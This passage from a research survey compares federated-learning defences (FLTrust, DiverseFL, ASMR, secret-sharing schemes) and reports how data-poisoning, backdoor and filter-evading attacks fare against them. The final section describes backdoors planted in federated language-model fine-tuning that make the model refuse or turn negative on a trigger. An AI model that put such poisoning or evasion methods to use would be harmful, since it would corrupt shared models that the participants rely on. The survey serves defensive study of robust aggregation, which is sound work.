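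This protects against a dishonest server but not a curious one, since the server reads everyone's parameters. The reference is the sum of all participants' parameters, so the filter also needs at least half of the participants to be honest. Lesaignoux and colleagues found an average accuracy loss below 4% under the attacks they tested, and the proofs took minutes to create and check.

### Splitting the parameters between servers

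If participants do not compute their own scores, they cannot misreport them. Two servers can compute the scores without either of them seeing a participant's parameters, by a method called secret sharing. A participant splits each parameter into two random-looking numbers that add up to it, and sends one to each server. A could split (0.6, 0.8) like this:

| | Share | Dot product with the reference (0.8, 0.6) |
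|---|---|---|
| First server | (5, −3) | 2.2 |
| Second server | (−4.4, 3.8) | −1.24 |
| Sum | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 |

The two partial results add up to A's score. The servers can later add up the same shares to form the average, so A can't be scored on one vector and contribute another. The servers also need to compute the vector's length, since A might not have scaled it to 1.

*Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression* (2025) uses two servers to compute lengths and cosines for a private version of FLTrust, and compresses the gradients to save work. ShieldFL, an earlier scheme described in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Scheme with Mitigating Model Poisoning Attacks* (2025), instead keeps Paillier encryption but splits the key between two servers.

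These designs depend on the servers not colluding, but even then the messages between them can reveal too much. *DSFL* (Herath, Rahulamathavan and colleagues, 2025) shows how a single dishonest participant could break LSFL, an earlier two-server scheme. In LSFL, a participant's parameter is the *average* of its two shares. Suppose participant 1 has the value 4 and sends shares of 7 and 1, while participant 2 has 10 and sends 5 and 15. The overall average is 7.

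To help with filtering, the second server takes half of each share it holds, subtracts the overall average, and sends the results to the first server. They are −6.5 for participant 1 and 0.5 for participant 2. If participant 1 also tells the first server that its second share was 1, that server can calculate

2 × (0.5 − (−6.5)) + 1 = 15

This is participant 2's second share. The first server already has the other share, 5, so it knows that participant 2's value is 10. It can work out every other participant's value the same way. Herath and colleagues fix this by having the servers compare averages of overlapping groups instead of individual values.

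*PRoVeFL* (2026) may have a weakness similar to that of the secret number l. Its servers know the reference. For each entry of an update, they jointly decrypt the product of that entry, the matching entry of the reference, and a masking number. The method requires the sum of these products to be proportional to the cosine, so the masking number must be the same for every entry. A server that sees all the products could then divide each one by the matching reference entry and learn the direction of the participant's update.

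Participants can also do the servers' work among themselves. In *Perfect Privacy for Discriminator-Based Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning* (2025), they compute FLTrust scores on shares of one another's updates. The method supports only addition and multiplication, so it replaces the cut-off at zero with a polynomial. One simple curve that roughly follows the original rule is

weight = 0.09 + 0.5 × cosine + 0.47 × cosine²

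This gives a weight of 0.09 to an update perpendicular to the reference and 0.06 to one pointing the opposite way, whereas FLTrust would give both zero. In a large model, random vectors are nearly perpendicular to the reference, so they would no longer be almost harmless. A polynomial with more terms can follow the cut-off more closely, but takes more computation.

Other private filters don't need a trusted reference. *FORTA* (2025) runs Krum on secret shares, and GISKARD finds an approximate median by counting. Each participant indicates whether its value is at or below a trial number, and small committees add up the answers without seeing them individually. The next trial number is lower if more than half the values are at or below the current one, and higher otherwise. Eleven steps locate a median between −1 and 1 to within 0.001. The committees add noise to the counts, so the result reveals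 little about any one participant. Touat and colleagues tested the method with up to a million participants, but it requires more than three quarters of them to be honest.

*SMTFL* (Zhao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) scores participants in groups of three rather than individually. Each group's members combine their gradients before sending them to the server, which checks how the total affects the model's performance. An honest participant grouped with a malicious one also gets a bad mark, but the groups change, so malicious participants collect bad marks faster. In the experiments, the method located malicious participants with over 95% accuracy and wrongly flagged at most 5% of honest ones.

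## Poor data and data that merely differ from the initiator's

Edemacu and colleagues tested the initiator scheme on handwritten digits and on small colour photographs. Every reliable participant had clean data of the same kind as the initiator's. To create unreliable participants, they mixed in pictures of the letters A to J from the notMNIST collection. The letter images are slightly smaller than the photographs, so the researchers padded them with zeros in the photograph experiment.

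| | Handwritten digits | Colour photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 10,000 digits | 11,000 photographs |
| Reliable participants | 4, each with 10,000 digits | 3, each with 11,000 photographs |
| Unreliable participants | 2, each with 5,000 digits and 5,000 letters | 1, with 6,000 photographs and 5,000 letters |
| Hidden layers of the neural network | 64 and 64 units | 64 and 128 units |

On each collection, they trained a logistic regression model with five local epochs per round and a neural network with varying numbers of local epochs. They compared the scheme with three alternatives. Centralized training pools the good data in one place, which real participants would refuse. Stand-alone training uses a single clean local dataset. Phong and Phuong's system uses everyone's parameters without checking them.

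In the logistic regression experiments, the reliable participants' parameters were highly similar to the initiator's, and the unreliable participants' were less similar. The scheme converged faster than the unfiltered system in all four experiments. With neural networks, only centralized training was more accurate than the scheme, though the scheme's accuracy dropped slightly when participants trained for 50 local epochs per round. The paper reports the accuracies only as graphs.

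The unfiltered system was less accurate than even stand-alone training, so a party with clean data would have done better not to join. The effect is surprisingly large, since letters made up only 14% of all training images in the first experiment and 9% in the second. Part of it may be unrelated to filtering, because Phong and Phuong designed the unfiltered system to pass one model from party to party, whereas the initiator scheme uses averaging. If Edemacu and colleagues ran the unfiltered system in its original form, their comparison mixes the effect of filtering with the effect of averaging.

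Filtering also discards good data in these experiments, because it can only reject whole participants, not individual bad images. Rejecting the two unreliable participants in the first experiment loses 10,000 genuine digits, a sixth of the total.

The threat model allows participants to upload false parameters, but none did in the experiments. Edemacu and colleagues also didn't test wrong labels, more than six participants or an initiator with poor data, and they don't report how often the filter excluded a reliable participant. Most importantly, no honest participant had unusual data. The letters were both useless for the task and unlike the initiator's images, so the results can't show whether the filter detects useless data or merely different data.

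### Faulty images from honest participants

In *ASMR*, Konstantin, Fuchs and Mukhopadhyay (2025) tested a more realistic kind of poor data. They also compared whole parameter vectors by angle, but without a trusted reference. Ten participants received equal shares of a collection of colorectal tissue images, which the model had to sort into nine types. The researchers added artifacts such as stray blood cells and grease spots to three participants' training images.

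ASMR computes each participant's average cosine distance (one minus the cosine) from all the others. It then divides that average by each other participant's average, and the mean of these ratios is the participant's outlier score. Suppose A, B and C are all 0.1 apart and D is 0.4 from each of them. The average distances are 0.2 for A, B and C and 0.4 for D, so the outlier scores are 0.83 for A, B and C and 2 for D. The server sorts the scores, finds the widest gap between consecutive scores and excludes everyone above it. In this example, it excludes only D.

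Dividing every distance by 100 would leave these scores unchanged. This helps when training starts from a pre-trained network, as it did here, and all the cosines are close to 1.

Of the four methods tested, only ASMR and a clustering method detected participants with artifacts in their data well both when the number of such participants was fixed and when it varied between rounds. But ASMR splits participants at the widest gap between their scores, so unless all the scores are equal, it excludes somebody even when everyone is honest and has good data. If honest participants' data differ, it will exclude the one with the most unusual data. Konstantin and colleagues tested ASMR only on participants with similar data and acknowledge that others should try it on different data.

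A server could also treat poor data and attacks differently. *Long-Short History of Gradients is All You Need* (Gupta and Luo, 2022) uses each participant's past gradients to separate attackers from honest participants who have some blurred or low-resolution images. This distinction does not address participants whose data are accurate but unusual.

### Does the filter discard what collaboration should add?

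An initiator may seek partners because it has too few examples or because it lacks some kinds of case altogether. A similarity filter suits the first problem, since participants with the same kind of data pass the filter and contribute more of it. The experiments of Edemacu and colleagues deal with this first problem.

With the second problem, the filter works against the purpose of collaborating. Like the children's hospital in the earlier example, a hospital with many patients who have a rare disease the initiator has never seen will tend to score lower the more it could add to the model.

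If the initiator wants a model only for patients like its own, it loses little by excluding hospitals with different patients. However, the rejected hospitals also receive the global model, which is trained without their patients' data.

*Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) measures the harm done by a filter's mistakes, using medical data divided as they were among real institutions: heart disease at four hospitals, breast cancer survival in six regions, and skin lesions at six centres. Malkani trained models with and without each institution, and then with that institution as an attacker. For a plain average with equal weights, the results show how much harm comes from excluding an honest institution and how much from including an attacker.

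| Institution | Share of training data | Points lost by leaving it out when honest | Points lost by including it when malicious, compared with leaving it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleveland (heart disease) | 41% | 8.2 | 7.2 |
| Hungary (heart disease) | 35% | 12.8 | 3.0 |
| Northeast (breast cancer) | 29% | 3.8 | 18.8 |
| Centre 0 (skin lesions) | 53% | 10.6 | 8.5 |

In three of the four cases, excluding an honest institution did more harm than including a malicious one. But these are the largest institutions, and the attacks were fairly mild ones, such as wrong labels, random noise and reversed updates of normal length. An attacker that scaled up its update could do far more damage to a plain average.

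The loss can be much larger for the excluded institution's own patients. Depending on the aggregation rule, leaving a hospital out lowered the model's accuracy on its own patients by up to 34.4 percentage points for heart disease and up to 42.0 for skin lesions.

Malkani also looked at which institutions lost influence when all of them were honest. The study's aggregation rules have no trusted reference, and most of them discounted the institution that sent the most distant updates. For heart disease, this was the smallest hospital, a Swiss one with 30 patients, which had between 49% and 66% of an equal share of influence. For skin lesions, it was the largest centre, which held more than half of the images but had 48% of an equal share under the median.

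This did harm for skin lesions, where the median's balanced accuracy was 44.3%, against 49.6% for a plain average, but not for heart disease, where the median was slightly better. A filter that used an initiator as its reference would discount whichever institution was least like the initiator.

### How often filters reject honest participants

Few studies report this directly. *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening* (Shrestha and Joshi, 2026) divided handwritten digits among 50 participants, ten of whom trained on wrong labels. Training ran for 100 rounds, and each round involved ten of the 50 participants.

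Their filter applies two tests. The first measures how an update changes the model's accuracy on 1,000 held-out images and rejects it only if the result is far below the round's median. The second compares the update with the coordinate-wise median of all updates in the round:

quality = (1 + cosine) / 2 × e^(−max(0, r − 1.5))

Here r is the update's length divided by the median length. The quality must be at least 0.55, so an update of normal length needs a cosine of at least 0.1.

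| | Moderately different data | Very different data |
|---|---|---|
| Honest updates accepted | 90.3% | 76.9% |
| Malicious updates rejected | 95.8% | 88.6% |
| Final accuracy with the filter | 98.4% | 95.3% |
| Final accuracy of a plain average | 72.8% | 79.6% |

In an average round, eight updates come from honest participants and two from malicious ones. With very different data, the filter therefore rejected about 1.85 honest updates and 1.77 malicious ones, so slightly more than half of its rejections were mistakes. The filter still did far better than a plain average. The overall rate doesn't show whether the mistakes were spread evenly or fell repeatedly on the participants with the rarest digits, which would be much worse for the model.

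*TinyGuard* (2026) reports a more favourable result, also on handwritten digits and with 20% of participants malicious. About 80% of the participants its filter flagged were malicious, and this share did not fall as honest participants' data became more different. If the filter caught every attacker, it also wrongly flagged about 6% of honest participants. The type of attack probably explains much of the difference from Shrestha and Joshi's result. The attackers in *TinyGuard* reversed their updates, and a reversed update does not resemble the result of any normal training. A participant with wrong labels trains normally, so its update is much easier to confuse with one from unusual data.

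In the system of Lesaignoux and colleagues, nobody can check afterwards whether the server accepted a particular upload, not even the participant who sent it. This secrecy hinders attackers, but it also prevents a hospital with a faulty scanner from learning of the fault from its rejected uploads. The system can set the threshold at the average score. Somebody then falls below it whenever the scores differ, even if everyone is honest.

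### A second vote on rejected models

*Preventing harm to the rare in combating the malicious* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) has participants re-evaluate rejected models, since some might be worth including. The server first accepts the five models that are closest to all the others. It sends the rest to every participant, and each participant tests them on its own test data and votes for those at least as accurate as the global model. Models with votes from more than half of the participants join the average. Voting takes time, so the server continues training and adds the approved models a few rounds late.

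The voting experiment had ten participants. Only one had any zeros among its handwritten digits, and two were malicious and voted at random. The comparison methods were Multi-Krum, which averages several of the vectors that Krum scores best, and FLAME, which groups models by cosine similarity and keeps the majority group. Both rejected the participant with the zeros every time. The table gives the results for the best version of the voting method.

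| Attack | Participant with zeros accepted, voting | Malicious models accepted, Multi-Krum | Malicious models accepted, FLAME | Malicious models accepted, voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 98.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Small shifts within the honest models' variation | 76.0% | 21.5% | 18.5% | 8.5% |
| Shifts as large as the distances between honest models allow | 73.5% | 17.0% | 29.3% | 10.3% |
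| Shifts tailored to the aggregation rule | 64.0% | 34.7% | 30.1% | 14.6% |

The voting method accepted the unusual participant far more often and also let in fewer malicious models. This is good evidence that security does not require rejecting unusual data, at least in a small test.

The vote accepted the participant with the zeros about three quarters of the time, but the global model still failed to recognise zeros when approved models entered the average with a fixed weight of one sixth. The successful versions used a separate model, trained by trial and error, to choose the weights, and it gave this participant more weight than ordinary ones.

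Two features of the experiment made it easier for the participant with the zeros to win the vote. Jiang and colleagues added images of every digit to each participant's test data, so the voters could see that a model had learned to recognise zeros. In a hospital consortium, someone would have to supply test cases of the rare disease. The participant with the zeros also had other digits, which helped its model match the global one on ordinary cases. A specialist clinic with only rare cases would probably lose the vote.

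Voting also conflicts with the privacy aims of the initiator scheme, because the voters see the rejected models. Jiang and colleagues assume that all participants can see one another's models anyway, and suggest that encryption could prevent this in future.

### More than one reference

The problem with the rare-disease hospital comes partly from comparing every participant with the same vector. DiverseFL, described earlier, avoids this by computing a separate reference for each participant from a sample of their data. *FoggyTrust* (Rassou and Gonzalez, 2026) uses one reference for each group of similar participants. Within each group, a local server applies FLTrust with its own root dataset. A central server then combines the groups' updates without scoring them again.

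The experiments used 100 participants in ten groups, with half of each participant's images coming from the group's main class. On small colour photographs, FoggyTrust beat ordinary FLTrust in every test except the one with wrong labels, and under two attacks its accuracy was more than 50% higher in relative terms. On handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, the differences were small and neither method was consistently better.

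The improvement requires more trusted data, because each of the ten groups had its own root dataset of 100 images, the same size as FLTrust's single root dataset. When Rassou and Gonzalez instead split 100 images among the groups, accuracy on handwritten digits with no attack fell from 96.3% to 78.8%.

A test on wildlife photographs had natural groups, because the cameras stood in African semi-desert, savanna and grassland. Plain averaging did best both without an attack and under each of two attacks. Under the stronger attack, FLTrust fell from 63.8% to 43.0%, while FoggyTrust fell only from 64.6% to 60.3%. Training lasted only 200 iterations, so plain averaging might not keep its lead in longer runs. But the result fits Malkani's finding that a defence can do more harm than the attack it prevents.

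Groups help a participant with rare data only if others have similar data. If only one hospital treats the disease, it needs a group of its own, and somebody has to find trusted examples for that group.

*FUSE* (2026) describes a method in which the server uses a small, trusted, labelled dataset to compute a reference direction for each class of data. The server then checks whether an update is a sum of non-negative multiples of these directions. In the earlier medical model, the direction for adults could be (1, 0) and the direction for children (0, 1). The children's hospital's update, (0, 0.9), passes because it is 0.9 times the children's direction, although its cosine with the initiator's update is 0. The update that helped adults and harmed children, (0.9, −0.9), had a cosine of 0.71 with the initiator's update and would have passed most thresholds, but it fails this check because it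 requires −0.9 times the children's direction. The method assumes that participants differ only in how much of each class they hold, and it needs trusted examples of every class.

*FUSE* also deals with a side effect of training methods meant to be fair. These methods multiply each participant's update by a power of its loss, which gives more influence to participants for whom the model works badly. If the power is 1 and two participants have losses of 2 and 0.5, the first participant's multiplier is four times the second's. A filter that rejects long updates may then reject the participants the method is meant to help.

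### Limiting influence instead of excluding

A server that is unsure about a participant can accept its updates but give them less weight. Shrestha and Joshi tested this by weighting every update according to trust and rejecting none. When participants' data were very different, accuracy was 96.4%, compared with 95.3% with their filter, but the difference is smaller than the filter's variation between runs. The weighted version let in every malicious update, so its safety depends on those updates' weights staying low.

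If the weights come from similarity to a single reference, the rare-disease hospital still gets little or no weight. Centred clipping is better for such a hospital. It limits how far any participant can pull the result away from a reference vector, usually the previous round's combined update. Suppose the reference is the initiator's update, (0.9, 0), and the limit is 0.5. The children's hospital sends (0, 0.9), which is 1.27 away. The server shortens the difference to 0.5, which turns the update into (0.55, 0.35) and keeps some of what the hospital learned about children. A malicious update of (−90, 0) becomes (0.4, 0), so it can't do much harm in one round.

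When everyone was honest in Malkani's tests, unweighted centred clipping scored within 0.2 points of a plain average for breast cancer and skin lesions and 2.5 points higher for heart disease. When one of the large institutions in the earlier table was malicious, including it rather than leaving it out lowered the score by 1.2 to 8.7 points with clipping and by 3.0 to 18.8 points with a plain average. Clipping still gave the Swiss hospital only 64% of an equal share.

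In *Secure Model Aggregation Against Poisoning Attacks for Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, Mao, Ye and colleagues (2024) group similar updates and combine the centres of the groups, so that many colluding participants count as one group and a lone honest participant can still influence the combined model. They measure fairness by how much the model's accuracy varies between honest participants, with less variation being fairer.

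By that measure, their method beat two others designed for fairness in most tests on handwritten digits and house numbers. It did worse in the hardest case, in which ten participants each held a single class and one was malicious. But the other two methods were about 20% less accurate on average in that case, so their accuracy was more equal across participants mainly because it was low for all of them.

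## Malicious participants who adapt to the filter

A filter may stop random vectors and reversed updates but fail against an attacker who knows how it works. In an adaptive attack, such an attacker searches for harmful vectors that the filter will accept. Edemacu and colleagues ran no tests with malicious participants, so the evidence has to come from related filters. FLTrust is the most thoroughly tested of these, but it compares updates rather than whole parameter vectors, and it weights participants instead of accepting or rejecting them.

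### FLTrust under attack

The strongest evidence for using a trusted reference still comes from experiments that Cao and colleagues published in 2021. They used six datasets, usually with 100 participants, 20 of them malicious. The server had 100 clean examples with the same mix of classes as the participants' combined data. All participants joined every round and took one training step before uploading.

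The adaptive attack searches numerically for malicious updates that push the global model as far as possible from where it would otherwise have gone. The attacker has more information than a real one is likely to have, including every honest update and the server's reference update.

The table shows error rates, the share of test examples the model gets wrong. With ten classes, random guessing gives an error rate of 0.90. The other methods are plain averaging, Krum, the trimmed mean and the median.

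| Data | Plain averaging, no attack | FLTrust, no attack | FLTrust, adaptive attack | Other methods, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, similar data | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 to 0.13 |
| Handwritten digits, different data | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.10 to 0.90 |
| Pictures of clothing | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.18 to 0.90 |
| Small colour photographs | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.58 to 0.90 |
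| Phone users' activities | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 to 0.19 |
| Tissue images | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.14 to 0.50 |

Under attack, FLTrust's error was never more than 0.04 above that of plain averaging without an attack. Although the attack was tailored to FLTrust, the other methods had a higher error, except that on the phone data plain averaging did slightly better than FLTrust and the trimmed mean did equally well.

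FLTrust also tolerated far more attackers than the median and the trimmed mean. On handwritten digits, with data that differed between participants, its error rate stayed low with up to 90% of participants malicious, while the error rates of the other two exceeded 0.85 once 40% were malicious. The 90% figure is less certain for the adaptive attack, because the paper also gives a limit of "over 40%" for the same dataset. On the other datasets, FLTrust withstood the adaptive attack with roughly 40% to 60% of participants malicious.

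Cao and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist. The search made only 100 adjustments to each malicious update, although the digit model has more than 100,000 parameters.

They also prove a bound on how far the global model can end up from the best one, whatever the number of malicious participants. The proof uses a limit on the distance between the combined gradient g and the true gradient G:

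|g − G| ≤ 3|g₀ − G| + 2|G|

Here g₀ is the server's reference gradient. Even if the reference is perfect, the right side is 2|G|, and a step in the wrong direction, g = −G, satisfies the inequality. The bound is therefore too loose to show that training makes progress, so the experiments are better evidence than the proof.

A more recent comparison supports FLTrust. *XFED* describes an attack in which compromised devices don't communicate with one another or know the server's rule. With 20% of participants malicious, the stronger version of the attack reduced FLTrust's accuracy by 2 to 9 percentage points across eight combinations of data and model. It reduced the accuracy of FLAME, which compares participants with one another, by 44 to 79 points. But none of the attacks in these tests was designed to beat FLTrust.

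*XFED* also objects that keeping clean data on the server violates the basic principle of federated learning that the server holds no participants' data. An initiator avoids this problem because it does not send its data to a server.

### Removing parts of FLTrust

Cao and colleagues also tested altered versions of FLTrust on handwritten digits with different data. In the backdoor test, attackers multiplied their updates by 100.

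| Version | Error, no attack | Error, backdoor with enlarged updates | Error, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Server's own update included in the average | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| No rescaling | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Only long updates rescaled | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Negative scores not set to zero | 0.28 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

The initiator scheme resembles two of the versions that failed, since it always includes the initiator's parameters and never rescales anyone's.

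The collapse to 0.94 when the server's update is included in the average is surprising, because that update is clean. Including it gives honest participants less weight, which could explain the rise from 0.05 to 0.07 without an attack but doesn't obviously explain why the model does worse than guessing.

The initiator scheme might have a similar weakness, but it differs from the altered FLTrust in two ways. In the altered FLTrust, the server's update has the maximum trust score but represents only 100 examples. An initiator's model counts the same as any accepted participant's, and in the experiments of Edemacu and colleagues it was trained on at least 10,000 examples. Nobody has tested whether always including the initiator's model creates this weakness.

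The failure without rescaling applies more directly here. Cosine similarity ignores length, so a hard threshold on updates would not have stopped the enlarged ones either. A threshold on whole parameters can sometimes detect them, because enlarging an update changes the direction of the parameter vector. Suppose the global parameters have length 10 and an update at right angles to them has length 0.1. Multiplying the update by 100 lowers the cosine between the participant's parameters and the starting point from almost 1 to 0.71. A threshold of 0.95 would probably catch this, but 0.05 or 0.5 would not. A participant that enlarges its whole parameter vector, rather than just the update, keeps the same score.

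### When the reference is biased

In the main experiments, the root examples had the same mix of classes as the participants' data. Cao and colleagues also ran tests in which they drew a growing share of the root examples from a single class. With ten classes, a balanced set has 10% of its examples in each class.

| Share of root examples from one class | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
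| Digits with different data, no attack | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| Digits with different data, adaptive attack | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Colour photographs, no attack | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Colour photographs, adaptive attack | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Moderate bias in the root examples did little harm, but as the bias grew, attacks succeeded well before ordinary training broke down. On pictures of clothing, when 60% of the root examples came from one class, the error was 0.15 without an attack and 0.90 with the adaptive attack. An organisation that checked only how well its model trained would have had little warning of this vulnerability. *XFED* reports a similar sensitivity on the Purchase dataset, where accuracy fell from 73.9% to 61.9% as the bias rose from 0.1 to 0.7.

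The initiator scheme probably shares this weakness, since its filter also evaluates every participant against one party's data. A biased initiator would also harm the model because its parameters are always included in the average.

### Very different models with the same score

A similarity score reduces thousands of numbers to one. In a model with 7,850 parameters, fixing the parameter vector's length and its cosine with the reference still leaves 7,848 dimensions in which the vector can vary. Some vectors with the same length and cosine are good models and others are useless, and the score cannot distinguish them.

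*Can We Trust the Similarity Measurement in Federated Learning?* presents an attack called Faker that exploits this weakness. The attacker knows which defence the server uses but cannot see the reference model or anyone else's data or model. It therefore relies on its own honestly trained model being close to the reference. The attacker benefits from the same assumption that makes a similarity filter useful, that good models resemble one another.

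Wang and colleagues count eight defences and tested six of them against the main attack. The other two were plain averaging, which served as a baseline, and FoolsGold, which they tested only against an attacker with several fake identities. There were 100 participants, 20 of them malicious, and each held images from five of the ten classes. The table gives the error without an attack and then with Faker.

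| Defence | Handwritten digits | Pictures of clothing | Colour photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 0.48 → 0.66 | 0.40 → 0.90 | 0.64 → 0.76 |
| Limits on length only | 0.11 → 0.18 | 0.19 → 0.34 | 0.52 → 0.90 |
| FLAME | 0.10 → 0.43 | 0.18 → 0.90 | 0.58 → 0.90 |
| ShieldFL | 0.09 → 0.90 | 0.54 → 0.90 | 0.56 → 0.90 |
| FLTrust | 0.09 → 0.90 | 0.17 → 0.60 | 0.55 → 0.85 |
| DiverseFL | 0.09 → 0.66 | 0.19 → 0.69 | 0.52 → 0.90 |

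The DiverseFL results matter most for the initiator scheme because, as Wang and colleagues describe it, the server trains one clean model and accepts or rejects each participant by comparing it with that model. In the original method, each participant has its own reference. Over 100 rounds on each dataset, the filter rejected no Faker models. With two older attacks, all the malicious models got past it in at most 6% of rounds.

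The filter requires only a positive cosine and a normal length. The initiator scheme's thresholds for neural networks rise to 0.7 or 0.95, which restricts an attacker more, but its thresholds for logistic regression are close to zero. The scheme also doesn't check length.

One malicious participant among 100 did much less damage. With DiverseFL, the error rose from 0.09 to 0.13 on digits and from 0.52 to 0.61 on photographs, and with FLTrust it rose by at most 0.03. Only ShieldFL collapsed. This is little reassurance for a small consortium, where one malicious member out of five is already 20% of the participants.

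Timing may help an attacker stay hidden. When the 20 attackers acted only once, as the model neared convergence, DiverseFL's error still rose from 0.19 to 0.30 on clothing, though only from 0.52 to 0.56 on photographs.

These results are hard to reconcile with those of Cao and colleagues. Wang and colleagues found that even an older type of attack raised FLTrust's error on colour photographs from 0.55 to 0.83. Cao and colleagues' adaptive attack, built with the same general method, raised the error only from 0.18 to 0.20. Wang and colleagues used a different model, which was much less accurate before the attack.

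Another possible reason is that Wang and colleagues describe all the defences as comparing whole models, whereas FLTrust compares updates. If they ran FLTrust that way, their results are weaker evidence about FLTrust but more relevant to the initiator scheme, which also compares whole models.

Some of the figures also conflict. With half the participants malicious, the paper gives FLTrust's error on digits as 0.11 in one table and 0.90 in another, and DiverseFL's as 0.10 and 0.81. The finding that Faker gets past these filters when 20% of participants are malicious is more consistent, since it appears on all three datasets.

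### Scoring a random part of the parameters

Wang and colleagues propose that the server score only a random subset of the parameters. The server picks a new subset each round, after everyone has uploaded, so an attacker can't know in advance which parameters will count.

When the filters scored about half of the parameters, Faker did almost no damage. With 20% of participants malicious, FLTrust's error on digits fell from 0.90 to 0.10, and DiverseFL's on photographs fell from 0.90 to 0.52. Even with half the participants malicious, both filters' errors stayed within 0.03 of their levels without an attack. The results matched those of a much slower filter that tests every model on clean data.

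It isn't clear why this works so well. A random half of 7,850 parameters should usually give a cosine within about 0.01 of the full score, as long as no small group of parameters dominates. A malicious model that passes comfortably on all its parameters should therefore also pass on half of them. Perhaps the Faker models only narrowly met the filters' limits, so a small change in the score was enough to reject them. If so, an attacker could leave a wider margin. These tests used the original attack, not one redesigned to beat random scoring.

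Random scoring would not fit the current initiator scheme, because each participant uploads its score and parameters together. The server would have to collect the parameters first and then send out a random part of the encrypted reference. Even then, random scoring would help only if participants no longer reported their own scores.

### Backdoors and wrong labels

A backdoored update can closely resemble an honest one, because the model must still work on ordinary inputs. Suppose a model has two parameters, where the first affects its output on ordinary inputs and the second affects its output only on inputs with the attacker's trigger. If the reference update is (5, 0), a backdoored update of (4, 3) has a cosine similarity of 0.8 to it, high enough to pass most thresholds.

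In tests by Cao and colleagues, backdoor attacks against FLTrust succeeded on at most 3% of the targeted inputs. On colour photographs, the attacks succeeded on all targeted inputs with plain averaging and on 96% with the median or the trimmed mean. But these attackers relied on enlarged updates, which FLTrust shrinks.

*Federated Art Chase* (2026) tests backdoor attacks in which malicious participants do not enlarge their updates. Ten participants trained a model to recognise ten kinds of sketch, such as circles, stars and T-shirts. The model had already been trained on similar sketches, and participants adjusted only its last layer, which has 12,810 parameters. Malicious participants put a small white mark on a fifth of their sketches, labelled the marked sketches as donuts, and then trained normally. The server had 1,000 clean sketches for its reference.

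| Malicious participants | Marked sketches classified as donuts, plain averaging | Marked sketches classified as donuts, FLTrust |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 21.9% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 31.3% | 4.0% |
| 100% | 54.7% | 50.2% |

Final accuracy on ordinary sketches was above 96% in every case, so it would not have revealed the attack. FLTrust slowed the backdoor but did not stop it. With half the participants malicious, the backdoor's success rate was still rising at the end, from 3.0% in round 40 to 4.0% in round 50.

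FLTrust achieved this without excluding anyone, since every participant had a positive score in every round. In the backdoor and wrong-label tests, honest participants' scores averaged between 0.38 and 0.43, and malicious participants' scores between 0.16 and 0.29. A hard threshold of 0.05 would have stopped few attackers, if any, and one of 0.5 would have rejected many honest participants. A threshold of about 0.33 would have separated the averages, but individual scores may overlap, and nobody would know the right value in advance.

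The benefit is even less likely to carry over to a filter that compares whole parameters. Training started from an already trained model, so the shared starting point could push every participant's similarity score close to 1. The initiator scheme also lacks the rescaling that seems to account for much of FLTrust's benefit. When half the participants were malicious, FLTrust reduced their combined weight only from 50% to 27%, but reduced the backdoor's success by a factor of almost eight.

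The attackers in *Federated Art Chase* did not adapt to the filter. Wang and colleagues tested an adaptive attack aimed at particular classes. With DiverseFL as the defence, accuracy on the targeted digits fell from 99% to 56%, while main-task accuracy fell only from 97% to 95%.

Wrong labels also produce plausible updates. In a second test in *Federated Art Chase*, malicious participants labelled their circles as donuts. Three malicious participants made the averaged model misclassify 12.6% of circles, and FLTrust reduced this to 0.8%. A different group of five had no effect even with plain averaging. The three held 64% of the circles and the five only 21%, so the attackers' share of the relevant data mattered more than their number. If a consortium depends on one hospital for data on a rare disease, that hospital could also do the most damage to the model's accuracy on that disease.

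Rassou and Gonzalez found that using a separate reference for each group did not help against wrong labels on pictures of clothing or colour photographs. They suggest that this is because updates trained on wrong labels are consistent with one another, and because scoring ten participants at a time instead of 100 leaves less room for error. The concern about small groups also applies to the initiator scheme, which Edemacu and colleagues tested with at most six participants besides the initiator.

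### Fine-tuning language models

When participants adapt a language model together, they usually train a small set of added parameters and leave the rest alone. In one of the models that *FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested, the added set had about 17 million parameters, compared with 6.7 billion in the full model. The tests had ten participants, up to four of them malicious. The malicious participants' backdoors made the model, for example, refuse a request or respond negatively when a trigger appeared.

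On the negative-response task, FLAME caught only 16% of malicious updates and rejected half of the honest ones. Rejecting half of all updates at random would have caught more of the malicious ones. FLAME relies on honest updates forming the largest similar group. Here, the honest updates pointed in many directions because participants had different data, while the malicious updates resembled one another because the attackers shared a goal.

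Chen and colleagues' own method therefore treats close agreement as suspicious. It links any two participants whose updates have a cosine similarity above 0.8 and looks for participants in unusual positions in the resulting network. It caught 95.5% of malicious updates and rejected 2.3% of honest ones.

However, the models in these experiments performed poorly. Chen and colleagues report a perplexity of 353 with their method and about 256,000 with plain averaging. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step, and both values are far too high for a useful language model. The filters might behave differently when training goes well.

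Chen and colleagues didn't test a filter with a trusted reference. If honest updates are so varied, many of them will score low against any single initiator. The initiator scheme also couldn't detect several participants agreeing too closely with each other, because it compares each one only with the initiator.

A backdoor can enter without a malicious participant. In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) studied honest participants who unknowingly train on contaminated text, for instance from public collections. When 10% of everyone's training data contained a backdoor, the backdoor worked on 93% to more than 99% of triggered questions. With 2% contaminated, it still worked on more than 70%.

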